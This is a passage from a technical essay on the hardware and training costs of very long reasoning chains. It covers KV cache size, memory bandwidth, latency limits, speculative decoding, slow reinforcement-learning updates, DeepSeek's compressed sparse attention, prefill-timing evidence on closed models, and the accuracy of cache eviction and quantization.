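The confusion may also come from attention scores. The model computes a score for every pair of tokens, so a full table of scores would have T² entries. But production software computes the scores in small blocks and never writes the full table to the chip's main memory (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems*).

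Without the cache, the total work would grow with the cube of the length. A million-token chain would take about 5 × 10²³ operations on the example model, about 350,000 times as many as with the cache.

On small machines, memory can run out well before a chain reaches a million tokens. Mao and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, running on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Even with the model's weights compressed to 4 bits each, the program crashes after roughly 24,000 tokens, fewer than the 32,000 that reasoning models routinely write on hard problems.

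Published statements about the cache are worth checking against the formula. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) states that the cache of a million-token chain "alone fills an entire H100" for R1-Distill 1.5B, which DeepSeek trained on the outputs of R1. The configuration file of a model derived from R1-Distill 1.5B, Nessii013's *MiniMath-R1-1.5B / config.json*, lists the dimensions. There are 28 layers, 2 KV heads, and 12 query heads over a width of 1,536, so the head dimension is 128.

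The formula then gives 2 × 28 × 2 × 128 = 14,336 numbers per token. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) lists the same figure for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same number of layers and heads according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). At two bytes per number, a million tokens take up 28.7 GB, a little over a third of an H100's memory. The cache would fill that memory at about 2.8 million tokens. Storing each number in 32 bits would raise the million-token cache to 57 GB, and giving every query head its own keys and values would raise it to 172 GB, so neither change explains the claim. The error is less than a factor of three and doesn't affect the paper's argument, which depends on the cache growing in proportion to length.

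### Why reading takes longer than arithmetic

A chip has to fetch a number from memory before computing with it. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the H100's peak speeds as 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 3.3 TB per second for reading from memory. The chip can therefore perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If the software does fewer operations than that with each byte, the chip waits for data part of the time.

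Providers avoid this problem for the weights by batching, or generating the next token for many users in the same step. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every user in the batch. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes and is used in two operations per user, so the chip performs one operation per byte for each user. About 300 users are enough to keep it fully busy.

Batching doesn't help with the cache, because each user has a different text and therefore different keys and values. In the example model, eight query heads share each stored number, and the chip does two operations with it for each head. That makes 16 operations for two bytes, or 8 per byte, when the chip could do 300. During attention, the chip therefore uses less than 3% of its arithmetic capacity. A bigger batch doesn't raise this percentage, because more users add operations and bytes in the same proportion.

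For this reason, Erdil concludes that open models with conventional attention are limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size once the context is long enough. The example model would need about 300 query heads per KV head to avoid this limit, but it has only 64 query heads in total. DeepSeek's models are an exception because they store a compressed cache and do more arithmetic in return.

A chain of 60 million tokens takes about a week to write at 100 tokens per second. One H100 running at peak speed would need about 1,300 hours for the arithmetic. The cache grows from nothing to 19.7 TB, so the chip reads an average of 9.8 TB per token, or 5.9 × 10²⁰ bytes over the whole chain. At 3.3 TB per second, these reads would take about 50,000 chip-hours. Reading the weights for every token would add at most about 700 chip-hours, so batching, which shares those weight reads among users, can save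 almost nothing.

Real chips don't sustain their peak speeds. Erdil assumes they reach 70% of the peak for arithmetic and 75% for memory, which raises the two figures to about 1,900 and 66,000 hours but hardly changes their ratio. Even at peak speed, a billion-token chain would take about 364,000 chip-hours for arithmetic and 13.8 million for reading the cache.

Processing a long prompt takes much less chip time than generating a chain of the same length. Both require the same amount of arithmetic, but in prefill the chip can use each key and value it reads for many tokens at once. If prefill reached the chip's peak speed, a million-token prompt would take about 24 chip-minutes on the example model. Writing a million tokens one at a time takes nearly 14 chip-hours for cache reads alone. A provider that accepts million-token documents therefore may not have enough chip time to let a model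 think for a million tokens.

Several techniques reduce the time spent on reading. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the bytes, but the imbalance remains because an H100 also does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so it reads its cache once for several tokens. By Erdil's formula, if the large model accepts each drafted token with a probability of 80%, it produces at most five tokens per reading on average. That would reduce the 50,000 hours to about 10,000 at best, not counting the small model's own work, and doubling the length would still quadruple the total.

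A provider can also batch long and short requests together to keep the arithmetic units busy while the chip reads the long caches. Erdil expects only limited gains from this. Mixing requests uses idle arithmetic capacity, but the long chain still takes up just as much memory bandwidth.

### Fewer users per chip

The cache also has to fit into memory alongside the weights and other users' caches. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, and the example model's weights take 140 GB, which leaves 500 GB for caches. That is enough for 381 users at 4,000 tokens each, but only one at a million tokens. At a little over 1.5 million tokens, even a single cache no longer fits.

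An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read all of its memory, so each step on a full server takes at least that long, whether the memory holds many short caches or a few long ones. Each step produces one token per user, and fewer users fit when caches are long, so the server produces far fewer tokens per hour. At Erdil's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this gives the following minimum costs.

| Tokens in each user's cache | Users per server | Minimum cost per million new tokens |
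|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 381 | $0.28 |
| 32,000 | 47 | $2.30 |
| 100,000 | 15 | $7.10 |
| 1 million | 1 | $79 |

These costs count only the time for reading memory, at peak speed and with a full server. They leave out communication between chips, idle hours and the provider's profit. Finn, whose company sells access to language models, puts the throughput of real systems at 20 to 50% of the theoretical peak, which would make the actual costs two to five times as high. Erdil's calculation for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, gives a similar result. With 100,000 tokens of context, reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens, and it takes longer than reading the weights once the batch has more than seven users.

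The table shows the resources needed to write a token at a given cache size. A chain's cache grows as the chain is written, so its average size is half its final size. A provider that staggers its users' chains, so that some are beginning while others are nearly finished, can therefore serve about twice as many as it could if they all reached full length together. Aghajohari and colleagues account for this in an appendix and find that, for very long chains, throughput is inversely proportional to length. At those lengths, a chain ten times as long has ten times as many tokens, and each takes about ten times as much machine time on average.

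When a cache is too large for one server, the provider has to split it across several, and the chips have to exchange data for every token. Erdil's model leaves out the extra communication that attention may then require. The 60-million-token chain would need 246 H100s just to hold its final cache, so the estimate of 50,000 chip-hours is probably too low.

At the lengths that models use today, long contexts slow generation measurably but moderately. When Aghajohari and colleagues trained R1-Distill 1.5B with chains of up to 24,000 tokens, it generated about 6,000 tokens per second on each H100. With a method that never keeps more than about 8,000 tokens in context, it generated 8,500. Mao and colleagues tested a compression method on an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote up to 32,000 tokens per problem. Shrinking the cache to about a tenth of its size raised throughput from 223 to 563 tokens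 per second, with no loss of accuracy on a mathematics competition. Throughput rose only two and a half times because the cache is not yet the only significant cost at these lengths.

Most providers nevertheless charge the same price per token at any context length. Erdil regards this as an approximation to the ideal price, which would depend on the mix of requests. The approximation gets worse as chains grow longer. A provider that set its price to cover the cost of the example model at 32,000 tokens of context would lose money at a million tokens, where each new token costs about 34 times as much to produce.

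## How long a very long chain takes to run

A customer who can pay for all the chips described in the previous section still has to wait for the result. *Optimus* (2026), a paper on serving language models, points out that the wait grows in proportion to the length of the output if the speed stays constant. At 100 tokens per second, a model writes about 60 million tokens in a week and a billion in 116 days. At 1,000 tokens per second, a billion tokens still take about 12 days.

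Waiting time alone makes the schedule very tight in Kokotajlo's scenario, which calls for a demonstration at a billion serial tokens within a year. A laboratory could run hundreds of problems in parallel and have all the results after four months. But if the results showed a flaw in the method, running a corrected version would take another four months, so the year allows only three rounds. Current output limits are far lower. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, DeepSeek's flagship model writes at most 384,000 tokens in one output, at 78.1 tokens per second. An output of that length takes 82 minutes.

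### Why more chips stop helping

Erdil divides the time for one pass through a model into four parts: arithmetic, reading from memory, sending data between chips, and latency, the fixed delay that every operation or message adds however small it is. Chips can calculate and read at the same time, so only the slower of those two counts. Communication comes on top:

time per token = communication + max(bytes read / (chips × bandwidth), operations / (chips × speed))

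For a single user, arithmetic adds little to the running time. Llama 3 70B, the example model from the previous section, needs 140 billion operations per token, which an H100 could do in 0.14 milliseconds. Reading the model's 140 GB of weights would take one H100 about 42 milliseconds, if they fitted into its memory. Splitting the weights among N chips divides this reading time by N.

But each chip then has only part of every result. After each large multiplication, the chips have to exchange their partial results and add them up, an operation called an all-reduce. The next multiplication can't start until it finishes. With four all-reduces per layer and 80 layers, that makes 320 for every token. In Erdil's simplest version, a message between neighbouring chips takes one microsecond and an all-reduce takes 2 × (√N − 1) microseconds, because more chips mean more hops. For the example model,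 this gives:

| H100s | Reading the weights | Communication | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

The model runs fastest on 26 chips and is slower on 100. Jacob Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022) calculated that, without latency, a provider willing to use its chips half as efficiently could make each pass four times as fast. Erdil argues that latency limits this tradeoff long before the budget does.

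In the simple model, a language model's maximum speed falls roughly with the square root of its parameter count and rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes generation about 26% faster. Erdil estimates the maximum for Llama 3 70B, with its weights stored in 8 bits, at 105 tokens per second on NVIDIA's V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. At a fixed cost per token, each new generation of chips has brought about 25% more speed, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take about ten generations.

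All these figures are for short contexts. If the bytes that the chips must read include the growing cache, the simple formula gives a maximum of about 150 tokens per second at a context of a million tokens, 40 at 60 million and 15 at a billion, using the best number of chips in each case (about 4,600 H100s at a billion). A billion-token chain with full attention would then take about a year and a half, rather than the 49 days it would take at a constant 235 tokens per second. This is a rough extrapolation, because it assumes that messages travel around a ring, a slow arrangement that nobody would choose for thousands of chips, but leaves out the extra communication that attention needs at such lengths.

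### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding also shortens the wait by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. The large model computes its own probability for each drafted token. If that is at least as high as the small model's, the token stays. Otherwise, it stays with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. In the draft "so x equals 4", for example, a "4" with a probability of 50% in the small model and 40% in the large one stays four times out of five. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens that have a higher probability in the large model than in the small one. The resulting text has exactly the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written it alone.

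To see what this gains, suppose a pass takes 10 milliseconds in the large model and one millisecond in the small one, and each drafted token has an 80% chance of acceptance. By Erdil's formula, a draft of four tokens yields

(1 − 0.8⁴) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 2.95 tokens

in 14 milliseconds, or one token every 4.7 milliseconds instead of every 10. With seven drafted tokens, the time falls to 4.3 milliseconds. With 20, it rises to 6.1, because most of the draft goes to waste.

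Erdil found acceptance rates between 70% and 90%, mostly by comparing large and small Llama models. In the full model of inference, which uses NVIDIA's actual communication delays, speculative decoding raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second and the cost per million tokens from $6.54 to $7.33. A provider can get this large, inexpensive speedup only once, and many already have. DeepSeek built a drafting module into the model it describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), so the speeds users see today may already include this gain.

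### Speed against cost

Most providers don't run their models at maximum speed, because slower generation lets more users share each reading of the weights. Larger batches also mean more data in every all-reduce. Erdil calculates that with 100 users per chip, the transfer alone can add 16 microseconds each time. A provider that wants speed therefore has to keep batches small and pay for idle hardware. The estimates below assume speculative decoding, weights stored in 8 bits, short contexts and H100s at $2 an hour. Erdil based the usual speed on the compromise between speed and price that best matched the market in 2024.

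| Model | Maximum speed (tokens/s) | Usual speed (tokens/s) | Cost per million tokens at usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 107 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 61 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 116 | $1.10 |

Faster communication between chips would raise these maximums a lot. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study by NVIDIA researchers of what hardware could achieve in principle, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculate a speed of 743 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B with 128,000 tokens of context. They assume 128 chips with memory like that of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, and 1.5 microseconds to synchronise them. Erdil assumes a longer delay, at least 6.8 microseconds for each all-reduce plus another 10 every time the number of servers involved doubles, so the two results are compatible. Davies and colleagues conclude that communication delays must fall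 to about one microsecond, or faster memory is wasted.

In the same study, when many users share those 128 chips, each gets only 42 tokens per second, but together they get 16,000. Running one chain at 743 tokens per second therefore takes up hardware that could produce about 22 times as many tokens for users who accept slower output.

Davies and colleagues think hardware can easily reach 2,000 tokens per second per user. They expect that reaching 10,000 or more will require smaller models, shorter contexts, or algorithms that generate more tokens in parallel. At 10,000 tokens per second, a billion tokens would take 28 hours.

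### Memory on the chip

An H100 stores the weights in memory chips mounted next to the processor. Some companies instead use SRAM, which is much faster and sits on the processor itself. As *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the speed for a single user can't exceed the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. For a 70-billion-parameter model in 16 bits, this limit is a few tens of tokens per second on even the fastest single device with conventional memory.

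However, SRAM takes up a lot of room. A Groq chip reads up to 80 TB per second, 24 times as fast as an H100, but holds only about 230 MB, so a large model has to be spread over hundreds of chips. In 2024 figures, Groq was two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips. This roughly matches Erdil's cube-root rule, since the cube root of 24 is 2.9.

Cerebras avoids much of the communication between chips by making a single processor out of a whole silicon wafer. Cerebras (2026) lists 44 GB of SRAM for its newest wafer and a memory bandwidth of 43.2 petabytes per second, about 13,000 times that of an H100. The company claims more than 4,400 tokens per second on GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly small open model. In *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), OpenAI promises up to 750 tokens per second from GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, on Cerebras hardware. That is up to 14 times the standard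 speed, but it is offered only to selected customers.

These machines work well for short contexts but are badly suited to very long chains with full attention. The example model's weights and a million-token cache total 468 GB, which would fill 11 wafers. A billion-token cache would fill more than 7,400 wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that the wafers have no area left for more memory, and that Cerebras plans to stack conventional memory on top of them two generations from now.

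### Speeds in 2026

Ordinary customers get much lower speeds. In autumn 2026, the *LLM Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a company independent of the model developers, listed GPT-6 Astra at 79 tokens per second and Claude Opus 5.5 at 97, both at their highest effort settings, and Gemini 4 Carbon at 83. At that setting, Claude Opus 5.5 took almost 11 minutes to begin its answer, enough time to generate about 62,000 tokens. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the highest-ranked open model, ran at 176 tokens per second. The fastest model on the list, Celeris-1, reached 1,663, but it had no intelligence score and a small context window of 131,000 tokens.

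| Model | Tokens per second | 1 million tokens | 60 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 3.5 hours | 8.8 days | 147 days |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 176 | 1.6 hours | 3.9 days | 66 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast (OpenAI's claim) | 750 | 22 minutes | 22 hours | 15 days |
| Celeris-1 | 1,663 | 10 minutes | 10 hours | 7 days |

These speed readings fluctuate. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* gives only 54 tokens per second for GPT-6 Astra at the same setting, and at that speed a billion tokens would take 214 days. The table also assumes that speed stays constant over the whole chain, even far beyond any of these models' context windows. This assumption is less unrealistic for some designs than for others. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model's operations per token rise by only a quarter between 4,000 and a million tokens of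 context.

A participant in the January 2025 thread assumed a speed of 70 tokens per second, which would still be a reasonable guess for the best models almost two years later. Hardware and software have improved, but developers can use such improvements to serve larger models or cut prices instead of generating tokens faster.

When parts of a problem don't depend on one another, a model can work on them in parallel and finish sooner than the total number of tokens suggests. *The Era of Agentic Organization* (2025) describes AsyncThink, a model that learns through reinforcement learning when to hand subtasks to parallel workers and when to collect their results. The researchers measure its delay by the critical path, the longest sequence of steps that each have to wait for the one before. If a billion tokens of work had a critical path of 50 million tokens, it would take about six days at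 100 tokens per second, and adding more parallel workers wouldn't shorten that.

### Training on chains that take a week

Long waits are a bigger problem for reinforcement learning than for ordinary use, because a chain has no answer to score until it ends. If every chain takes a week and the next batch has to come from the updated model, the developer gets 52 updates a year. More chips allow more chains per update, which makes each update more reliable but doesn't increase the number of updates.

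Fifty-two updates a year is very few. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 6,000 updates and a 30-billion-parameter model for 1,450. At that rate, these runs would take about 115 and 28 years.

Chains of ordinary length already cause a milder form of the problem. *DORA* (2026) estimates that generating them takes 50% to 80% of the time in each training step. Most large training runs still wait for a complete batch before they update the model, according to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so a few unusually long chains leave most of the chips idle. Adding chips helps only marginally, according to *Part II: ROLL Flash* (2025). Some developers start more chains than they need and drop the unfinished ones once they have enough. According to *DORA*, this discards the chains from which the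 model could learn most about extended reasoning, and biases the remaining data towards short chains.

In asynchronous training, the model keeps generating chains while the developer trains it on the finished ones. By the time a long chain ends, the weights have changed, so the chain reflects an older version of the model. Training can become unstable if the gap between versions is too large, so *ROLL Flash* limits how many versions may separate the start of a chain from its use in training. A limit of one version is common, but *Laminar* (2025) finds it too small to keep training from waiting for the longest chains.

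Hu and colleagues report stable training with a lag of four versions for their smaller model and eight for the larger one. If a week-long chain can lag by eight versions when it ends, the developer can make eight updates a week, or 416 a year, and 1,450 updates take three and a half years instead of 28. Updating every hour would require training to tolerate a lag of 168 versions, far more than in those runs.

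A developer can also pause unfinished chains at each update and have the updated model continue them. The later part of each chain then comes from a recent version, but a week-long chain may contain text from dozens of versions, and it can still be scored only at the end. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists better scheduling, partial or shortened chains, and speculative decoding as the remedies for long chains in training. Of these, only speculative decoding makes a complete chain finish sooner. Methods that limit the context, such as the one Aghajohari and colleagues used, reduce the compute needed for long training chains but not the number of tokens the model has to write in sequence.

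Rewards for partial progress would avoid the wait. A developer could score a proof attempt each time Lean accepted another lemma, and update the model daily instead of weekly. Such rewards would also help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps deserve credit for a success. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) shows that errors occur at widely varying points in long chains, and argues that a single reward after thousands of tokens is therefore a poor guide to what went wrong. With 60 million tokens, the signal would be far weaker. This is evidence against relying on final rewards for very long chains, but it doesn't show that partial ones would work well. A model rewarded for every correct lemma may learn to prove many that lead nowhere. Good intermediate scores would be even harder to design for open-ended research, where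 people often can't tell for months whether an approach is promising.

The least demanding option is to train on short chains and hope that the skill extends to long ones. The 84-hour run in which GPT-6 Astra disproved an Erdős conjecture is indirect evidence that it can. Training on chains of that length would allow only about 100 strictly sequential updates a year, so OpenAI probably taught the model most of what it used there on shorter tasks, though the company hasn't disclosed how. But the run may not have been a single chain of thought. There is also evidence that skills don't extend easily. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, models answering directly became less accurate over 100 turns, even with a corrected history. At 100 tokens per second, each test of whether the skill had extended to a billion-token chain would take four months, 33 times as long as the Erdős run.

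## Attention designs that lower the growth

With full attention, a 60-million-token chain on Llama 3 70B would take about 50,000 chip-hours, nearly all spent reading the keys and values of earlier tokens. Developers have found many ways to store less for each token or to read less of the cache at each step. Most of these designs reduce compute or memory use at every length but don't change how it grows as the chain gets longer. Those that do change the growth leave the model without exact access to part of its earlier text.

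Lowering the constant factor still helps, though more with memory than with computation. A design that cuts the cache to a hundredth of its size lets a chain grow a hundred times as long in the same memory. Cutting the attention work to a hundredth allows only about ten times the length for the same computation, because that work grows quadratically with length.

### What each design changes

One group of methods shrinks the entry that each token adds to the cache. In Llama 3 70B, every eight attention heads share one KV head, so the cache is an eighth of the size it would be if each of the 64 heads had its own keys and values. Latent compression stores one short vector per token in each layer, and all the heads work from that. Quantization stores each number in 8, 4 or even 2 bits instead of 16. A model can also store fewer entries by merging the keys and values of neighbouring tokens or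 by letting several layers share a single set. All of these methods divide the size of the cache by a fixed number, so a chain ten times as long still needs a cache ten times as large.

Sparse selection keeps the whole cache but limits how much of it attention uses. For each new token, the model picks a fixed number of entries, perhaps a thousand, and ignores the rest, so attention takes the same amount of compute at every position. In DeepSeek's models, an indexer chooses the entries by computing a simple relevance score for every entry in the cache. The scoring work per token therefore still grows in proportion to the length of the text, though it is much less than full attention would require.

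In a sliding window, a layer attends only to the most recent tokens, such as the last 128. Information from earlier tokens can still arrive by passing through several layers, but with 40 layers it can travel at most 40 × 128 = 5,120 tokens, and earlier work that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites found the effective reach to be much shorter. Eviction sets a size limit on the cache, and the software deletes the entries that seem least useful when the cache is full. Linear attention and state-space layers fold each token into a state of fixed size instead of keeping separate entries.

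| Design | Cache after t tokens | Work for the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Proportional to t | Proportional to t |
| Shared heads, latent compression, lower precision, merged tokens, shared layers | Proportional to t, smaller constant | Proportional to t, usually with a smaller constant |
| Sparse selection with an indexer | Proportional to t | Constant for attention, proportional to t for the indexer |
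| Sliding window | Constant | Constant |
| Eviction to a fixed budget | Constant | Constant |
| Linear attention, state-space layers | Constant | Constant |

Many models combine several of these designs. According to Epoch AI, the open models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 have three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, which cuts the quadratic part of the work to a quarter. The full-attention layers still determine how the work grows on very long texts. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash go further by using sparse attention in those layers.

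### DeepSeek's route to 890 bytes per token

DeepSeek publishes its models' dimensions, so its progress is easy to follow. V3.2 already used sparse selection and latent compression. In June, DeepSeek (2026) described V4, which alternates between two kinds of attention layer.

The first kind uses compressed sparse attention. For every four tokens, the layer stores one entry, a weighted average over those four tokens and the four before them, with weights that the model computes from the text. At a million tokens, this leaves 250,000 entries. The indexer then gives each entry s the score

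I(s) = Σ w_h · ReLU(q_h · k_s)

Here k_s is a short key for the entry, the 64 query vectors q_h and weights w_h come from the new token, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, attention uses the 1,024 entries with the highest scores. It also uses the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent text tends to matter most and a token can't use the compressed entry of its own unfinished group.

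In the layers with heavily compressed attention, each entry represents 128 tokens. A million tokens yield about 7,800 entries, few enough for each layer to attend to all of them without an indexer. These layers give the model a coarse view of the whole context, while the other layers let it look up details.

At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache, even though V4-Pro uses more parameters for each token. DeepSeek reports that the smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's computation and 7% of its cache. These figures are estimates from the models' dimensions, with low-precision operations given less weight, not measured running times.

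Computation per token still grows with context length. V4-Pro has about 30 layers with an indexer, and scoring one entry takes 64 × 128 × 2 operations. At a million tokens, the indexer needs about 120 billion operations for each new token, compared with 98 billion for multiplying by the model's weights. The overall computational load remains low because the indexer runs in 4-bit arithmetic, which is less demanding. At ten million tokens, the indexer would need 1.2 trillion operations for each new token.

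To limit the growth in compute and memory, V4.1-Flash (September 2026) shares work across layers. Only four of its 40 layers build their own long-range cache and score every entry in it. Another four reuse an earlier layer's entries but make a new selection from them. Thirty layers reuse both the entries and the selection, and the first two use only a sliding window.

The last 20 layers also use a hierarchical indexer. The first of them scores every position in the text, selects the 512 highest-scoring ones for its own use, and passes on a shortlist of up to 2,048 blocks of eight tokens. When a later layer makes a new selection, it searches only these positions, at most 16,384, however long the text is. A possible drawback is that if the first layer leaves out a passage, no later layer in this half of the network can select it.

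The published settings imply that V4.1-Flash's long-range cache takes up 890 bytes per token. Each entry takes 288 bytes, made up of 512 four-bit numbers and one byte of scaling information for every 16 of them. The indexer's key adds 68 bytes, for a total of 356 bytes per entry. Three layers store one entry for every two tokens and a fourth stores one for every token, which gives 2.5 entries, or 890 bytes, per token. Although V4.1-Flash merges fewer tokens into each entry than V4 does, its cache is smaller, mainly because only four layers have one and DeepSeek stores the entries in about half as many bits.

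The table compares these caches with Llama 3 70B's. The values for V3.2 and V4 are approximate because they come from ratios DeepSeek reports.

| Model | Cache per token | At 1 million tokens | At 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 328 KB | 328 GB | 328 TB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50 KB | 50 GB | 50 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 KB | 5 GB | 5 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.6 KB | 3.6 GB | 3.6 TB |
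| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.89 GB | 890 GB |

A billion-token cache of 890 GB would fit in the memory of 12 H100s, compared with 4,096 for the example model. But V4.1-Flash supports only one million tokens of context, so no one has run the case in the last column.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the computation per token as "nearly constant" because it rises by only a quarter between 4,000 and a million tokens. But the increase, which comes from the four layers that scan the whole context, is proportional to length. If this trend continued, a token at position one billion would need about 250 times as much computation as one at position 4,000. For Llama 3 70B, the factor is about 17,400.

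The saving in reading is even larger, because for each new token the four scanning layers read only the indexer's keys, which take up 170 of the 890 bytes. By the method used for the example model, reading the cache would take about 26 chip-hours instead of 50,000 for a 60-million-token chain, and about 7,200 instead of 13.8 million for a billion-token chain. Reading time still grows with the square of the chain's length, so reducing it by a factor of nearly 2,000 allows a chain a little more than 40 times as long for the same reading time.

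Nobody knows whether the selection would still work with a billion tokens. A layer that picks 512 positions would use about one in two million of them, and it gets no signal that it has missed something important. DeepSeek trained the model mostly on sequences of 64,000 tokens and used sequences of up to a million only towards the end.

The evidence that this compression is harmless within a million tokens comes from DeepSeek itself. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model does substantially better than V4-Flash with a cache a quarter the size, and that storing the cache in four bits reduces accuracy only slightly. However, V4.1-Flash also has about twice as many parameters and newer training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression. DeepSeek trained the model with sparse attention from the start and with a four-bit cache in the later stages, so the model could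 adapt to both.

### Traces of attention in closed models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't say what kind of attention their models use, but their response times give some clues. Epoch AI measured how long several models took to produce the first token of an answer to prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. Most of each prompt was text from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, and the instruction at the end was to reply with the single word "OK". The researchers switched reasoning off. Near the start of each prompt they put a number that changed with every request, so that the provider couldn't reuse earlier work on the text after it. They sent the requests one at a time, with the lengths in random order, and fitted a curve to the results:

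waiting time = α + βx + γx²

where x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. A γ well above zero suggests full attention.

In 112 requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, delay grew almost linearly with prompt length, with a γ of −0.2 and a 95% interval from about −1.2 to 1.3. An extra 10,000 tokens added 0.13 seconds at any length. For GPT-5.6 Sol, γ was 10.4, and the same 10,000 tokens added 0.14 seconds to a prompt of 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds to a prompt of a million. γ was 8.0 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 11.6 for GPT-6 Astra. Two other statistical methods, which treat delays from busy servers differently, gave similar results for the GPT-5.6 and Claude models.

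The result for Claude Opus 5 is less certain. The best estimate of 1.6 is close to linear, but the times varied so much that the interval runs from −6.3 to 9.7, which includes a curve as steep as Terra's.

OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 Sol seems to have moved away from full attention. Its γ is 4.8, 59% below that of GPT-6 Sol. It is slower than GPT-6 Sol on prompts of 50,000 tokens (2.3 seconds versus 1.3) but faster on prompts of 850,000 (15.1 versus 17.4), as expected if it does more fixed work per token and less attention. A change of hardware or serving software could also have contributed.

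Even the steeper curves are milder than those of older open models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the quadratic term overtakes the linear one at about 1.1 million tokens. For the arithmetic alone in Llama 3 70B, it does so at 107,000 tokens. The comparison is rough because the linear term includes everything that takes longer with a longer prompt, but it suggests that OpenAI had already reduced attention work before GPT-6.1.

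These times are all for prefill, so they are only indirect evidence of how long it takes to write a long chain. During decode, reading the cache slows attention so much that each attention operation in Llama 3 70B takes nearly 40 times as much chip time as its share of the arithmetic suggests. If attention were 2% of the prefill arithmetic at some length, too little to visibly bend the curve, it could still take about 40% of the decode time, even with the weights shared among a large batch of users.

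Developers can also design a model to use less compute per token when processing a prompt than when generating text. In V4.1-Flash, most prompt tokens pass through only the first half of the layers and use 8 billion parameters, while each generated token passes through all the layers and uses 16 billion. Timing the model on prompts would therefore underestimate the compute its chains of thought need.

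### What compression costs in accuracy

DeepSeek's methods require training a new model. Eviction and quantization work with existing models, which makes them attractive to anyone who runs open models, but they are less effective on long chains of thought than on long prompts.

The question usually comes at the end of a long prompt, so the software can use it to decide which passages to keep when compressing the cache. SnapKV, a popular eviction method, keeps the parts of the prompt that the last few tokens attend to and deletes the others. But a reasoning model may start from a prompt of only 100 tokens and write 20,000 more, in which case compressing the prompt saves almost nothing. The software has to delete parts of the chain itself, before anyone knows which intermediate results the model will need later.

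In *Hold Onto That Thought*, Liu and colleagues compared five eviction methods on eight sets of reasoning problems, with caches limited to between 128 and 512 tokens. With a full cache, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, solved 70% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K. With StreamingLLM, which keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, it solved 6% with a 128-token cache and 56% with a 512-token cache. With H2O, which keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, it solved 37% and 61%. The best method was a version of SnapKV that the researchers adapted to repeat its selection every 128 tokens as the chain grows. With this method, the model solved 72% at both cache sizes, as good as with the full cache. On the harder MATH-500, it solved 42% with 128 tokens and 46% with the full cache.

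Some of the weaker methods also made the chains longer. When the cache has lost an important step, the model may repeat itself and never reach an answer, so a smaller cache can require more computation. But the test provides little evidence about long chains, because Liu and colleagues stopped every output at 2,048 tokens. On MATH-500, the same model wrote 1,727 tokens on average even with a full cache, so the limit probably cut off many attempts.

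Liu, Li and colleagues explain in *PM-KVQ* that small quantization errors accumulate over a long chain. The model computes each new token from slightly inaccurate keys and values, then stores the results with further small errors for later tokens to use. Developers also tend to calibrate the rounding on short texts, which don't show the full range of the key components that change slowly with position. PM-KVQ starts with more bits and reduces them gradually as memory fills. It also stretches the positions in short calibration texts to imitate long ones.

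*ThinKV* (Ramachandran, Neseem and colleagues, 2026) combines quantization with eviction. It divides the chain into segments of 128 tokens and sorts them by how concentrated the model's attention is, into types that roughly correspond to reasoning, carrying out a calculation, and changing direction (such as "Wait, that can't be right"). It stores segments of the last type at two bits per number and the others at four. Whenever the model changes direction, the software shrinks all earlier segments, first to 64 tokens, then to 32, and so on down to four.

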